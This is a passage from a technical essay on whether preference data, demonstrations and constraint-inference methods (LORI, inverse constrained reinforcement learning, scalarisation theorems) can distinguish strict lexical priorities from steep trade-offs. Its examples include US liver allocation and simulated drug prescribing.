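They tested priors of different strengths on 20 datasets from earlier research on heuristics, and a prior of intermediate strength predicted best on all 20. They conclude that a heuristic is usually too rigid, because "no amount of data can overcome the heuristics' inductive biases". But like Peltola and colleagues' data on city populations, these datasets concern facts, such as house prices, so predicting them well is not evidence that anyone's values have an intermediate form.

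Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2021), in *Robust Priors for Regularized Regression*, pull regression weights towards those of a heuristic instead of towards zero. For take-the-best, the target weights are powers of two, ordered by how well each attribute predicts. A stronger penalty brings the model closer to take-the-best, so how lexicographic the result looks depends largely on the strength of the penalty. If these weights were applied to amounts instead of yes/no attributes, three units of one good would outweigh one unit of the good ranked just above it.

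Researchers often choose the strength of a prior by testing predictions on comparisons they held back. This works when the candidate priors lead to different predictions for those comparisons. *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off*, for instance, uses Bayes factors to pick the model that best matches each subject's answers, and checks the choice by cross-validation. But if the held-back comparisons also stop at 100 headaches per death, exchange rates of 150 and a billion predict them equally well. A learner could instead base the prior on trades that other people have accepted, which would be evidence provided the official resembles those people.

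### Simplicity

The best argument for the lexical model is that it explains the refusals without any adjustable number. It predicts that the official will refuse the next offer, however large, while the steep trade-off fits her refusals only if its exchange rate is raised after each one. If she has refused a thousand, a million and a billion headaches, it seems arbitrary to say that her limit lies just beyond the last offer. The Bayes factor favours the lexical model because the trade-off spreads its probability over many possible answers, most of which she didn't give.

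Supporters of heuristics can add a psychological argument. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* presents heuristics as plausible accounts of thinking because they need little computation. *Cognitive Processes in Decisions Under Risk are not the Same* contrasts the limited search of take-the-best with weighing and adding all the evidence. If the official uses take-the-best, she never computes an exchange rate.

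The psychological argument is weaker than it looks, because a lexicographic rule isn't always the easiest to carry out. In *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017) found that people took longer to apply take-the-best, a lexicographic rule, than tallying, and did worse with it under time pressure, even though it uses less information. The result reversed when a different display made the relevant information easier to find. Even if the official uses a lexicographic rule for ordinary offers, she might stop and think when offered a trillion headaches.

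Leaving out the exchange rate makes the lexical model only slightly simpler. The trade-off model needs a rate above the tested range, but the rate need not be precise, and "a trillion" is hardly more complicated to state than "infinity". A learner who penalises models for the length of their description would therefore favour the lexical model only slightly, and its advantage would grow very slowly as the offers got larger. Favouring the simpler model also involves an assumption about which preferences people are likely to have. *Cognitive success* notes that no method of inductive inference is reliable, or even optimal, in every environment. The assumption is reasonable if most people who refuse a billion would refuse any offer, but the official's own refusals can't establish that.

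## A method that infers ordered rewards: liver allocation and cancer treatment

Fitting a single reward always produces some exchange rate between deaths and headaches. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, by Alihan Hüyük, William Zame and Mihaela van der Schaar, describes a method, LORI, that can represent a priority instead by fitting several rewards in order of importance. Unlike the algorithms that sort known attributes such as price and colour, LORI also infers what each reward measures. They tested it on simulated cancer treatment and on real decisions about who received donated livers in the United States. In the liver study, they concluded that if one patient's need exceeds another's by more than 65 days, no benefit to the other patient can outweigh it. Much of this apparent lexical priority comes from the form of the model rather than from the data.

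### How LORI works

LORI extends the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose options *x* and *y* differ by Δ on one of the rewards. The model counts *x* as significantly better on that reward with probability

$$\sigma(\alpha(\Delta - \varepsilon)),$$

and as significantly worse with probability σ(α(−Δ − ε)). Otherwise the options tie on it. The threshold ε is the difference at which *x* has an even chance of counting as better, and α controls how consistent the choices are. Each reward has its own α and ε. The second reward matters only when the options tie on the first, so with two rewards

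$$P(x \succ y) = P(x \text{ better on } r_1) + P(\text{tie on } r_1)\,P(x \text{ better on } r_2).$$

If the options tie on both rewards, the model leaves the choice open.

LORI searches for the rewards and thresholds that make the recorded comparisons most probable. The search also determines the order of the rewards, because swapping two rewards gives another candidate to compare. The researcher still has to choose the number of rewards and their general form, such as linear.

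A reward can combine several goods, so the ordered model contains the weighted sum as a special case. If the first threshold is zero, options never tie on the first reward and the second never matters. The model is then a Bradley-Terry model whose reward could be *Wg* + *s* for any exchange rate *W*. At the other extreme, if the thresholds shrink to zero while α grows much faster, the choices approach a strict lexical order. Both extremes can fit a record of error-free lexical choices arbitrarily closely, so LORI's fit to that record does not favor the strict order over a steep trade-off.

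### Three points in a cycle

The thresholds do let LORI fit some choices that no single reward can. Hüyük and colleagues give an example with three options whose two rewards are (−0.6, 2), (0, 0) and (0.6, −2), with every α and ε set to 1. Preferences among them form a cycle for the same reason as in Tversky's gambles. Neighbouring options differ by only 0.6 on the first reward, so the second reward, which favours the earlier option in each pair, tends to decide. The outer two differ by 1.2 on the first reward, which favours the third option.

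The cycle is weak because the choices are noisy. In the model, the first option beats the second with a probability of 48 per cent, loses to it with 42 per cent, and ties with it with 10 per cent. The same probabilities apply to the second option against the third. The third option beats the first with a probability of 55 per cent. Hüyük and colleagues state that all three probabilities exceed one half, which is true if ties are split evenly.

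They use the example to argue that representing preferences can require more than one reward, but a cycle that depends on a threshold is not evidence of a strict priority. The liver data are also poorly suited to finding cycles, because someone who receives a liver normally leaves the waiting list and cannot lose a later comparison. A cycle would have to involve types of patient instead of individuals.

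### A simulated clinician

In the cancer study, chemotherapy shrinks a tumour but also lowers the patient's white blood cell count. The simulated expert compares whole courses of treatment. She first prefers a higher average cell count, up to a cap of five. If two courses tie on that, she prefers the smaller average tumour. Her choices are noisy, with a threshold of 0.1 for a significant difference on each criterion. When two courses have the same capped cell count, she treats them as tied 80 per cent of the time, and she treats a difference of 0.2 as significant 90 per cent of the time.

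Hüyük and colleagues gave LORI 1,000 of the expert's comparisons and tested it on 1,000 more. They compared it with two methods that fit a single reward, T-REX, which uses the same comparisons, and Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which uses demonstrated treatments. In an appendix they repeated the study with an expert who gives neither goal priority. This second expert's reward is 0.8 times the average cell count minus 0.2 times the average tumour volume, so she would accept a tumour four units larger for a cell count one unit higher.

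| Method | Accuracy, ordered expert | Accuracy, weighted-sum expert |
|---|---|---|
| LORI, two ordered rewards | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| T-REX, one reward | 89.1% | 97.0% |
| Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | 88.1% | 94.5% |

LORI predicted the expert without a priority more accurately than the expert with one. For the expert without a priority, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of T-REX, which assumed the correct kind of preference. This is expected, because LORI's model includes the weighted sum as a special case. LORI's 96.9 per cent accuracy for this expert therefore does not show that the clinician puts one criterion first.

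LORI's lead over T-REX with the ordered expert is better evidence than its accuracy alone, because the lead disappeared when the expert had no priority. The lead is still hard to interpret. It was 3.3 percentage points over five repetitions, and LORI's error bar was 2.7 points. LORI's rewards could also level off, as the expert's interest in the cell count does, while T-REX's reward was linear. T-REX's reward therefore had to keep increasing as the count rose from six to eight, a change the expert ignores. A single reward of the form *W* × min(5, average count) − average tumour volume would have avoided this mistake without any priority. It could not have reproduced the expert's threshold exactly, and Hüyük and colleagues did not test it, so nobody knows how much of the lead it would have removed.

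They also used the learned rewards to train treatment policies, and LORI again did well when there was no priority to find. The weighted-sum expert preferred the results of LORI's policy to those of T-REX's policy 56 per cent of the time, and to those of the supposedly optimal policy 54 per cent of the time. The second result may be because the policy with the highest average reward need not win most head-to-head comparisons, or because the training was imperfect. Since LORI can produce a good policy without a priority to find, a good policy is no better evidence of a priority than accurate predictions are.

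In another simulation, an agent ranked ten rewards by importance, and LORI learned from 10,000 of the agent's comparisons. Adding rewards to the model reduced its error up to the seventh reward but not beyond, because the last three rarely decided a comparison and noise hid their effect. A learner can therefore miss a good that a person cares about when more important goods nearly always determine the choice.

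### Who received a liver

For the liver study, Hüyük and colleagues used US records of patients on the waiting list in 2019. They measured need by how few days a patient would survive without a transplant, and benefit by how many extra days the available liver would give. Both were estimates from statistical models. If one patient would survive 100 days without a transplant and another 165, the first has 65 days more need.

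The data covered 4,070 patients and 3,942 livers. Each time a liver went to a patient, the researchers recorded a preference for that patient over every other patient who could have had it. This produced 2,450,718 comparisons, about 620 per liver, so the comparisons are far from independent. If a liver went to someone because of blood type or distance, which neither reward includes, that one decision could add hundreds of misleading comparisons.

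T-REX's single reward was

$$r = 0.0086 \times \text{benefit} + 0.0137 \times \text{need},$$

which makes a day of need worth about 1.6 days of benefit at every level. LORI's two rewards were

$$r_1 = 0.0001 \times \text{benefit} + 0.0139 \times \text{need},$$
$$r_2 = 0.0562 \times \text{benefit} + 0.0002 \times \text{need},$$

with thresholds of 0.8944 and 1.8830. The first reward is almost entirely about need and the second almost entirely about benefit. Dividing the first threshold by the weight on need gives 0.8944/0.0139, or about 64 days, which is where the figure of 65 comes from.

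Below that point, LORI's model trades need against benefit much as a weighted sum would. If one patient has 30 days more need, the other has an even chance with about 30 days more benefit. If the difference in need is 60 days, an even chance takes about 75 days more benefit, and the benefit required rises steeply after that.

### How much of "any" comes from the model

The claim that no benefit can outweigh a need difference above 65 days depends first on rounding benefit's weight in LORI's first reward from 0.0001 to zero. With the unrounded weight, 139 days of benefit offset one day of need, so a large enough benefit can outweigh any need difference, as in T-REX's model. LORI cannot return a weight of exactly zero, because it searches over the logarithms of the weights and so always returns positive ones.

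If the weight were really zero, even an enormous benefit could at most win every time the patients tied on need. The second column below shows how often the needier patient would still be preferred in that case. The last column uses the published weight of 0.0001 and shows how much benefit would give the other patient an even chance.

| Difference in need | Needier patient preferred, if benefit had no weight in the first reward | Benefit needed for even odds at the published weight |
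|---|---|---|
| 70 days | 52% | about 2 years |
| 100 days | 62% | about 14 years |
| 200 days | 87% | about 52 years |

The last column is imprecise because the published weights are rounded, and the 14 years could be anything from 9 to 27. But if no two patients competing for the same liver differed by that much in benefit, the records contain no choices that test the rate at which benefit could outweigh 100 days of need.

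The second column also shows that "cannot be outweighed" means only that the needier patient remains the more likely choice. Hüyük and colleagues write that a need difference above 65 days ends up "guaranteeing" that the needier patient gets the liver. But even with no weight on benefit in the first reward, their model would give the other patient a 38 per cent chance of getting it at a difference of 100 days.

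The existence of a cut-off also follows from the form of the model. The algorithm searches over the logarithm of the threshold too, so LORI always returns a threshold above zero. When the first reward depends almost entirely on need, dividing the threshold by the weight on need gives a number of days above which benefit appears to have no effect. The data determined that this number was 64 rather than 20 or 200. The pattern would have been weaker if the fitted threshold had been close to zero or if benefit had received a larger weight in the first reward, but neither happened. This suggests that additional benefit counted for less and less, which T-REX's straight line cannot represent.

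A curved single reward could represent it, such as need + 64*B*/(*B* + 30), where *B* is the benefit in days and is never negative. The second term stays below 64, so no benefit outweighs a need difference of 64 days or more. Another possible reward, need + 14 ln(1 + *B*), is unbounded. Raising the benefit from 10 days to 1,000 is then worth about 63 days of need, but outweighing 100 days of need would take an increase from 10 days to about 38 years. The two curves and LORI's model could be hard to tell apart in practice. Hüyük and colleagues compared LORI only with the linear reward, and they report no accuracy figures for either model on the liver data.

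### Evidence from the procedure

They consider it reasonable for need to come first in the learned rewards, mainly because of how the US system allocates livers rather than because of the fit. The system offers livers according to a score called MELD, which measures how sick a patient is and ignores how much the patient would benefit. Clinicians may then turn an offer down and wait for a liver that would help their patient more. Need therefore determines the offers, and benefit determines whether clinicians accept them.

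The written rules confirm part of this. OPTN (2017), a policy proposal from the network that runs organ allocation in the United States, describes the system behind the 2019 data. Livers for adults went first to the most urgent patients in a region, then to others by descending MELD score, with local and regional sharing. According to Cafarella (2021), *Calculate Median MELD at Transplant around Donor Hospital and Update Sorting*, the computer at that time sorted patients within each class by score, then blood type compatibility, then waiting time.

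That is a lexical order, and anyone can learn it by reading the rule. Within a class, no amount of waiting moves a patient ahead of someone with a higher score, even a wait longer than any patient has ever had. Records of past matches could not establish this, because they include no waits that long. Evidence about procedure can therefore tell us about priorities above the range that choices have tested, as long as people would keep following the rule in extreme cases.

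But the rule's lexical order differs from the one LORI reported. The rule ranks waiting time below the score and does not include benefit. Need is not the first criterion, because OPTN (2023) notes that a very urgent patient in a lower class may not rank ahead of patients in a higher one. The score is an imperfect measure of need. Cafarella describes it as a combination of laboratory values, so the first criterion within each class contains trade-offs. A transplant centre can also request a different score for a patient whose calculated score seems to understate the urgency.

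Benefit affects allocation when clinicians respond to offers. According to *Heterogeneous donor circles for fair liver transplant allocation*, the transplant surgeon or physician consults the patient and then decides whether to accept. Refusals are common. *Risk Aversion, Organ Utilization and Changing Behavior* cites a US study by Goldberg and colleagues in which clinicians accepted 8,882 of 23,740 livers (37 per cent) for the first-ranked patient. The data on who received each liver therefore reflect both the official ranking and many clinicians' decisions, so the learned rewards may not describe the preferences of any one person or institution.

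A refusal can also override a difference in need of any size. Suppose clinicians decline every liver that would add less than a year to their patient's life. Each liver then goes to the neediest patient for whom it would add at least a year. The result is the same as if the system had first removed everyone who would gain less than a year and then ranked the rest by need. A minimum benefit has priority over need here, even though the system considers need first. Real clinicians decline livers for other reasons too, but the example shows that the order of steps doesn't by itself establish the order of priorities.

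A lexical rule also does not show that the people who wrote it have lexical values. By 2024 the network was planning to give up its classes. OPTN (2024) criticises the "hard boundaries" these classes create between patients and proposes a composite score based on all the attributes at once. A learner could read the exchange rates from the score's weights. The people responsible for the old rule were apparently willing to make trade-offs that it forbade, and may have tolerated the hard boundaries because they were simple to administer.

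British liver allocation would be a useful test of LORI because its written rule differs from the American one. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* describes a scheme introduced in 2018 for livers from donors who died by brain death. Patients who will not live long without a transplant come first, ordered by waiting time, and a Transplant Benefit Score helps allocate livers among patients on the elective list. Hüyük and colleagues took their methods for estimating need and benefit from the British system. If LORI still put need far ahead of benefit among elective patients, that would cast doubt on what it inferred from the American data.

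### Letting experts decline to rank

Pairwise comparisons force the official to choose between a death and many headaches even when she finds the choice impossible. Developers often discard such cases as errors, but Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) keep them as data in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*. Their expert can prefer either option, call the two equally good, or label them incomparable. They interpret incomparability as a sign that two objectives conflict.

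Their model gives each label a score and turns the scores into probabilities with the logit formula. With two objectives, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first option's advantages on each, negative where it is worse. The scores are

| Label | Score |
|---|---|
| First option better | (δ₁ + δ₂)/2 |
| Second option better | −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2 |
| Equally good | α |
| Incomparable | β + γ\|δ₁ − δ₂\|/√2 |

With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1, an option that is 3 better on one objective and 3 worse on the other gets the label "incomparable" 94 per cent of the time. This figure is the same whichever objective the option is better on, because swapping δ₁ and δ₂ leaves every score unchanged.

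This symmetry limits what a learner can identify from the labels. Drago and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited labels on a sufficiently varied set of pairs, a learner can recover two objectives but not which is which, and can recover the strength of the conflict between them only up to an unknown scale. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the labels equally well. The learner can always recover the sum of the objectives, and in their linear model that sum gives a finite exchange rate between deaths and headaches. The learner must also know the number of objectives in advance.

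None of this could reveal a lexical priority, because Drago and colleagues' model excludes one. It requires "incomparable" to be the most likely label when each option is far better than the other on some objective. An official who gave preventing deaths lexical priority over relieving headaches would prefer the programme that prevents more deaths, however many headaches the other relieved. Neither she nor an official with a steep trade-off would label any of these pairs incomparable, except perhaps by mistake.

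The label "incomparable" could still be evidence against a lexical priority. If the official repeatedly and sincerely applies it to a choice between one death and 100 headaches, she is not following a strict lexical order, which would rank the two programmes. She is not applying a constant exchange rate either, since that would rank them or make them equally good.

If she understands the instructions to mean that two programmes are "incomparable" when each does better on a different good, she will use that label whenever one prevents more deaths and the other relieves more headaches, whatever her priorities. Those labels would help a learner discover that she cares about two separate goods. To find out which she puts first, the learner would still have to ask which programme she would choose. That is an ordinary pairwise comparison, with the usual limits.

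## Demonstrations: a forbidden action or a heavily penalised one

A learner can also watch what people do instead of asking them questions. Suppose a doctor never prescribes a certain drug, although it relieves more headaches than the drugs she does prescribe. She may regard the drug as forbidden because it occasionally kills a patient, or she may just assign each death a very large penalty. If she faces finitely many situations, each with finitely many possible actions, both explanations can predict the same behaviour.

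### Policies and rewards

Researchers represent what an agent wants in a Markov decision process with a reward for each action in each state and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward *t* steps ahead counts γ^*t* times as much as one now. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value *J* is the expected discounted sum of the rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would make the observed behaviour optimal, or nearly optimal if the method allows for mistakes.

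The simplest process has a single decision. The doctor gives each patient one of three drugs:

| Drug | Chance of death | Headaches relieved |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 3 |

If she gives lexical priority to avoiding deaths, she prescribes C. If she has a constant exchange rate of *W* headaches per death, B is worth 10 − *W*/10,000 to her, so she also prescribes C whenever *W* is above 70,000.

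### Why a steep trade-off copies a strict order

The same holds for every finite process, however many steps it has. The *M*/*m* proof doesn't cover this directly, because it relies on there being a smallest difference in the greater good. A doctor who may randomise has infinitely many policies. She could prescribe B to one patient in a thousand, or one in a million, making the difference in expected deaths as small as she likes.

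The solution is to look at how often a policy takes each action. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define this frequency as

$$\mu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

Up to a constant factor, a policy's value is the sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards. The achievable frequencies are the non-negative ones that satisfy one linear equation per state, which balances visits to the state against arrivals. These conditions define a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. Each corner comes from a policy that never randomises. With ten states and three actions, there are at most 59,049 such policies.

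Now let $J_1$ be a policy's value on the greater reward and $J_2$ its value on the lesser one. Let *m* be the gap between the best and the next-best value of $J_1$ among the corners, and let *M* be the gap between the highest and lowest values of $J_2$. Choose any positive δ below *M*'s inverse times *m*, that is, δ < *m*/*M*, and score policies by

$$J_1 + \delta J_2.$$

A corner that falls short of the best $J_1$ loses at least *m* and gains at most δ*M*, which is less than *m*, so it cannot have the highest score. Among the corners with the best $J_1$, the one with the highest $J_2$ wins. A weighted sum over a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner, or at several corners and all the mixtures of them. The policies with the highest score are therefore exactly the ones that a lexical agent would consider best. (If all the corners tie on either reward, any positive δ works.)

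For the doctor, *M* is 8 headaches and *m* is 1/10,000 of a death, so any exchange rate above 80,000 headaches per death is enough. The exact bound is again lower, at 70,000, and randomising doesn't change it. Prescribing B instead of C with probability *q* adds *q*/10,000 expected deaths and relieves 7*q* more headaches on average, so the ratio is 70,000 for every *q*.

The argument extends to any finite set of environments. Each environment has its own bound, and an agent whose exchange rate is above the largest bound behaves lexically in every environment in the set. If the doctor also works in a clinic where B kills only one patient in a million, the bound there is 7 million, and a rate of 8 million reproduces her behaviour in both places. Only an infinite series of environments with ever smaller risks would rule out every rate. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler scalar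 reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed, although their theory is about preferences that hold in any environment.

The argument depends on the number of actions being finite. Suppose instead that the doctor can choose any dose *x* from 0 to 1 of a drug that relieves *x* headaches and kills with probability *x*²/10,000. A lexical doctor gives none. A doctor with exchange rate *W* maximises *x* − *Wx*²/10,000 and gives a dose of 5,000/*W*, which is 0.05 when *W* is 100,000 and is never zero. A doctor who chooses exactly zero makes infinitely many comparisons at once, so a learner who was sure of the exact dose and sure that the doctor chose optimally could rule out every constant exchange rate. If the learner could measure doses only to the nearest thousandth, however, a recorded dose of zero would be consistent with every rate above 10 million.

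### Skalse and Abate's theorem

A theorem in reinforcement learning seems to contradict the polytope argument. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a lexicographic objective cannot usually be expressed as a scalar reward. They define the objective by ranking policies. Policy π₁ is worse than π₂ when there is some *i* such that

$$J_i(\pi_1) < J_i(\pi_2) \quad\text{and}\quad J_j(\pi_1) = J_j(\pi_2) \text{ for all } j < i.$$

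A scalar reward *scalarises* this objective if it ranks all policies in the same order, with the states, actions, transition probabilities, starting distribution and discount factor unchanged. Skalse and Abate prove that no reward scalarises the objective if it contains at least two non-trivial rewards that are neither equivalent nor opposite. A trivial reward gives every policy the same value, equivalent rewards rank all policies identically, and opposite rewards rank them in reverse order.

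The proof uses another of their theorems, which they compare to John Harsanyi's theorem about combining individuals' utilities into a social one. If some scalar reward reproduces an objective's ranking of all policies, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. It is therefore enough to show that every weighted sum ranks some policies incorrectly.

In the three-drug example, let *W* be 100,000 and compare two policies that are both worse than always prescribing C. The first always prescribes A and is worth 2. The second prescribes B with probability *q* and C otherwise, and is worth 3 − 3*q*. The weighted sum prefers the second policy when *q* is below one third and treats the two as tied at one third. The lexical doctor always prefers the first, because the second sometimes kills. Raising *W* to 10 million limits the mistake to values of *q* below about one in a thousand, but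 no finite *W* eliminates it.

There is no contradiction, because the polytope argument concerns only the best policies. Both the lexical doctor and the one with a rate of 100,000 would choose C, and they disagree only about policies that neither would choose. Skalse and Abate note that if expressing a task only meant making a desired policy optimal, a scalar reward could express any task whose desired policy is deterministic and doesn't change over time. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a finite lexicographic process has a policy of this kind that is optimal from every starting state, provided that future rewards are discounted on every criterion.

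Skalse and Abate prefer the stronger requirement because training algorithms in complex environments seldom find the best policy. A developer who used the weighted sum with *W* = 100,000 might get a system that prescribes B to a tenth of patients because training missed the policy that always prescribes A. The requirement is less useful for a learner who observes demonstrations, since an optimal doctor never shows how she ranks inferior policies. The learner could ask her to compare some of them, but a finite list of comparisons would again be consistent with every sufficiently high rate.

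### A constraint and a penalty explain the same path

Many researchers model forbidden actions as constraints instead of rewards. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an expert can reach a goal by two paths. The shorter path earns 10 but passes through a certain state. The longer path avoids this state and earns 9, and the expert always takes it. A learner could conclude that the state is forbidden, or that entering it carries a penalty of 1 + η for some positive η. With η = 0.5, the shorter path is worth 8.5 after the penalty, so both explanations predict the longer path.

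The explanations lead to different choices when the rewards change. In a new environment, the longer path earns only 9 − 2η, which is 8. An agent with the learned constraint still takes it, while an agent with the learned penalty switches to the shorter path, which is still worth 8.5. Liu and colleagues conclude that constraints and penalties generalise differently. That is right for any particular penalty, but their new environment depends on η. If we fix the longer path's new reward at 8, an agent with any penalty above 2 takes the same path as an agent with the constraint in both environments. The example shows that a learner can choose too small a penalty, but it does not give an observation that would exclude every penalty.

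A constraint also differs from a lexical priority, although both can forbid trades. Shakerinava and colleagues compare three problems, where *R* is the risk of disaster and *C* is the cost:

- Constraint: minimise *C* subject to *R* ≤ δ.
- Penalty: minimise *C* + λ*R*.
- Lexical priority: minimise *R*, then minimise *C* among the options that tie on *R*.

If δ is zero and a risk-free option exists, the constraint and the lexical priority give the same answer. If δ is above zero, the constrained agent accepts risk up to that limit if doing so reduces the cost, while the lexical agent accepts no avoidable risk. The two also differ if every drug carries some risk of death. A doctor under a strict ban then has no permitted choice, whereas a lexical doctor picks the drug with the lowest risk. A learner who saw this choice would have evidence against a strict ban, but a doctor with a steep trade-off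 would have made it too.

### Why constraint-inference methods assume a known reward

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a process whose reward they already know and look for the constraints that best explain the demonstrations. They assume that an expert takes a permitted path τ with a probability proportional to $e^{r(\tau)}$, where *r*(τ) is its total reward, and never takes a forbidden one. For a set of constraints *C* that permits every demonstrated path, the probability of the demonstrations *D* is

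$$P(D \mid C) = \prod_{\tau\in D}\frac{e^{r(\tau)}}{Z_C},$$

where $Z_C$ is the sum of $e^{r}$ over all permitted paths. Since the learner knows the rewards, the top of the fraction is fixed. The way to raise the probability is to reduce $Z_C$, by forbidding high-reward paths that the expert never took. Their algorithm adds constraints one at a time, always choosing the one that raises the probability most.

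Suppose the two paths in the survey's example are the only ones, and the learner sees ten demonstrations of the longer path. Without a constraint, an expert would take that path only 27 per cent of the time, so the probability of ten in a row would be about two in a million. If the shorter path is forbidden, the probability is 1. The demonstrations are therefore strong evidence for a constraint over no constraint. But if the shorter path instead carried a penalty of 11, the probability of ten in a row would be 99.95 per cent, and a larger penalty would bring it closer to 1. The learner reports a constraint rather than a penalty because the method considers only constraints.

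If the learner did not know the rewards, the demonstrations would not even be evidence that a constraint or penalty exists. The shorter path might earn 0 instead of 10, and then ten demonstrations of the longer path would have a probability of 99.9 per cent without either. Liu and colleagues say that researchers assume the rewards are known because many combinations of rewards and constraints explain the same behaviour, and fixing the rewards makes the constraints easier to identify. This is a strong assumption for human values, because the learner usually doesn't know how much a person wants the lesser good either.

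Even when the reward is known, many possible constraints fit the demonstrations. Forbidding everything the expert never did would make the demonstrations most probable, so these methods add a preference for few constraints. In another of the survey's examples, three forbidden regions fit the same path. The method keeps the one the expert took a detour to avoid, because the other two would hardly have affected the route. Avoiding a state is therefore evidence of a constraint only when entering it would have been rewarding.

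*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by Malik and colleagues, extends the approach to continuous states and actions. A neural network outputs φ, the probability that an action is permitted. In the survey's account, the model then adds β log φ to a path's reward for each action on the path. With β = 1, an action with φ = 0.001 lowers the reward by about 6.9. The penalty is finite whenever φ is above zero, so a learned "constraint" with φ close to zero is a steep trade-off.

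Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a related method as imposing hard constraints through a penalty of minus infinity. That penalty is also the logarithm of a classifier's output, so it is infinite only where the output is exactly zero. Their benchmark trains artificial experts under constraints the researchers added, because nobody knows the exact constraints human drivers obey. As with Moussa and Liu's hidden lists, a high score is therefore not evidence that real drivers have constraints rather than large penalties.

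### What a binding limit hides

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the opposite problem, in which the learner knows the constraint and must infer the reward. In their example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2, but may take the second at most 75 per cent of the time, much as a hospital might limit the use of a risky drug. The agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for varying its actions. Without the limit, it would choose the second action 88 per cent of the time, so the constraint binds, meaning that the agent goes right up to the limit of 75 per cent.

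A learner who sees this behaviour cannot recover the reward of 2, because any difference in reward above ln 3 (about 1.10) would also bring the agent up to the limit. A learner who didn't know about the limit would infer a difference of exactly ln 3 and wrongly predict that removing the limit would change nothing. More generally, the paper proves that when a safety limit binds, increasing the reward for whatever it restricts by any amount does not change the agent's best policy. The behaviour therefore gives only a lower bound on that reward.

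They also prove that in this setting a constraint is equivalent to some penalty. In the example, a penalty of 0.90 on the second action produces the same 75 per cent as the limit. The equivalence holds only while everything else stays the same. If the reward for the second action rises from 2 to 3, an agent under the limit still chooses it 75 per cent of the time, while an agent with the 0.90 penalty chooses it 89 per cent.

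Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learned reward gives the right behaviour under all slightly different transition probabilities and all possible limits only if it matches the true reward exactly, apart from an added constant. A learner cannot recover the reward this precisely if the reward could be any function and the process has more than one state. It can if it considers only weighted sums of known features that meet a technical condition, but this restriction again excludes lexical priorities before the learner sees any behaviour.

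### Which differences a learner can detect and which ones matter

It may not matter that several rewards fit the same data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, offer a general way to check. Let *f*(*R*) be the data that an agent with reward *R* would produce, given unlimited observation. Let *g*(*R*) be whatever the learner wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy in some environment. The data are sufficient for this use if

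$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

for every pair of rewards. In other words, any two rewards that the data cannot distinguish must lead to the same answer.

Suppose *f* records the doctor's best choice among the original three drugs. Exchange rates of 80,000 and a billion then produce the same data. The difference is harmless if the learner wants to treat the same kind of patient with the same drugs, but it matters if the learner wants to run the clinic where B kills one patient in a million, because a doctor with a rate of 80,000 would prescribe B there and one with a rate of a billion would not. Skalse and colleagues consider only scalar rewards, but we can add the lexical doctor to the comparison. She makes the same choices in both clinics as the doctor with a rate of a billion, so a learner concerned only with these two clinics doesn't need to distinguish those two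 doctors.

Demonstrators who make mistakes can reveal more than perfect ones. In one common model, an agent chooses actions with logit probabilities. If the learner knows how error-prone the agent is, the frequency of a bad action shows how bad the agent thinks it is. A doctor with a rate of 150,000 and moderate noise would prescribe B to about one patient in 4,000. With unlimited data, the learner could work out her rate from this frequency. But after 1,000 patients there is a 78 per cent chance that she has never prescribed B, and the learner would have to wait even longer if her rate were higher.

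Even unlimited data from this kind of agent leave two ambiguities. One is potential shaping, which adds rewards for reaching certain states and takes them back later, and never changes the best policy. The other comes from moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping its expected reward the same. This second ambiguity affects what we can infer from the doctor's behaviour about how she values death. Suppose she has a rate of 100,000, so that the risk in prescribing B is as bad to her as ten headaches. Another doctor doesn't mind deaths as such, but finds prescribing B as bad as ten headaches, whatever happens to the patient. The two doctors behave identically, including in the mistakes they make.

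If a manufacturer reduced B's risk to one in a million, the first doctor would count the danger as a tenth of a headache and prescribe B, while the second would still avoid it. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, wherever the transition probabilities differ between two environments, a reward function can fit all the data from the first and still have any expected value in the second. The result requires that rewards be allowed to depend on the outcome of an action, as a penalty for death does.

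### Learning from several environments

Observing choices in several environments can reduce these ambiguities. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Cao and colleagues with showing this in 2021 for one model of noisy behaviour. If the learner also saw both doctors choose after B became safer, their choices would reveal which of them minded deaths. Each new environment can also extend the range over which a lexical priority has been tested, if it offers more of the lesser good per unit of the greater one than any earlier environment did.

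Recent methods for learning constraints use variety in several ways. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a multi-task method that still assumes a known reward. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) drops that assumption and uses several experts in one environment. The experts obey the same hard constraints but want different things, so the method groups their paths and infers separate reward weights for each group along with the shared constraints. If even the experts who would gain most from entering a state avoid it, any penalty for entering must exceed the largest of those gains. This makes a small penalty less plausible but does not rule out a large one.

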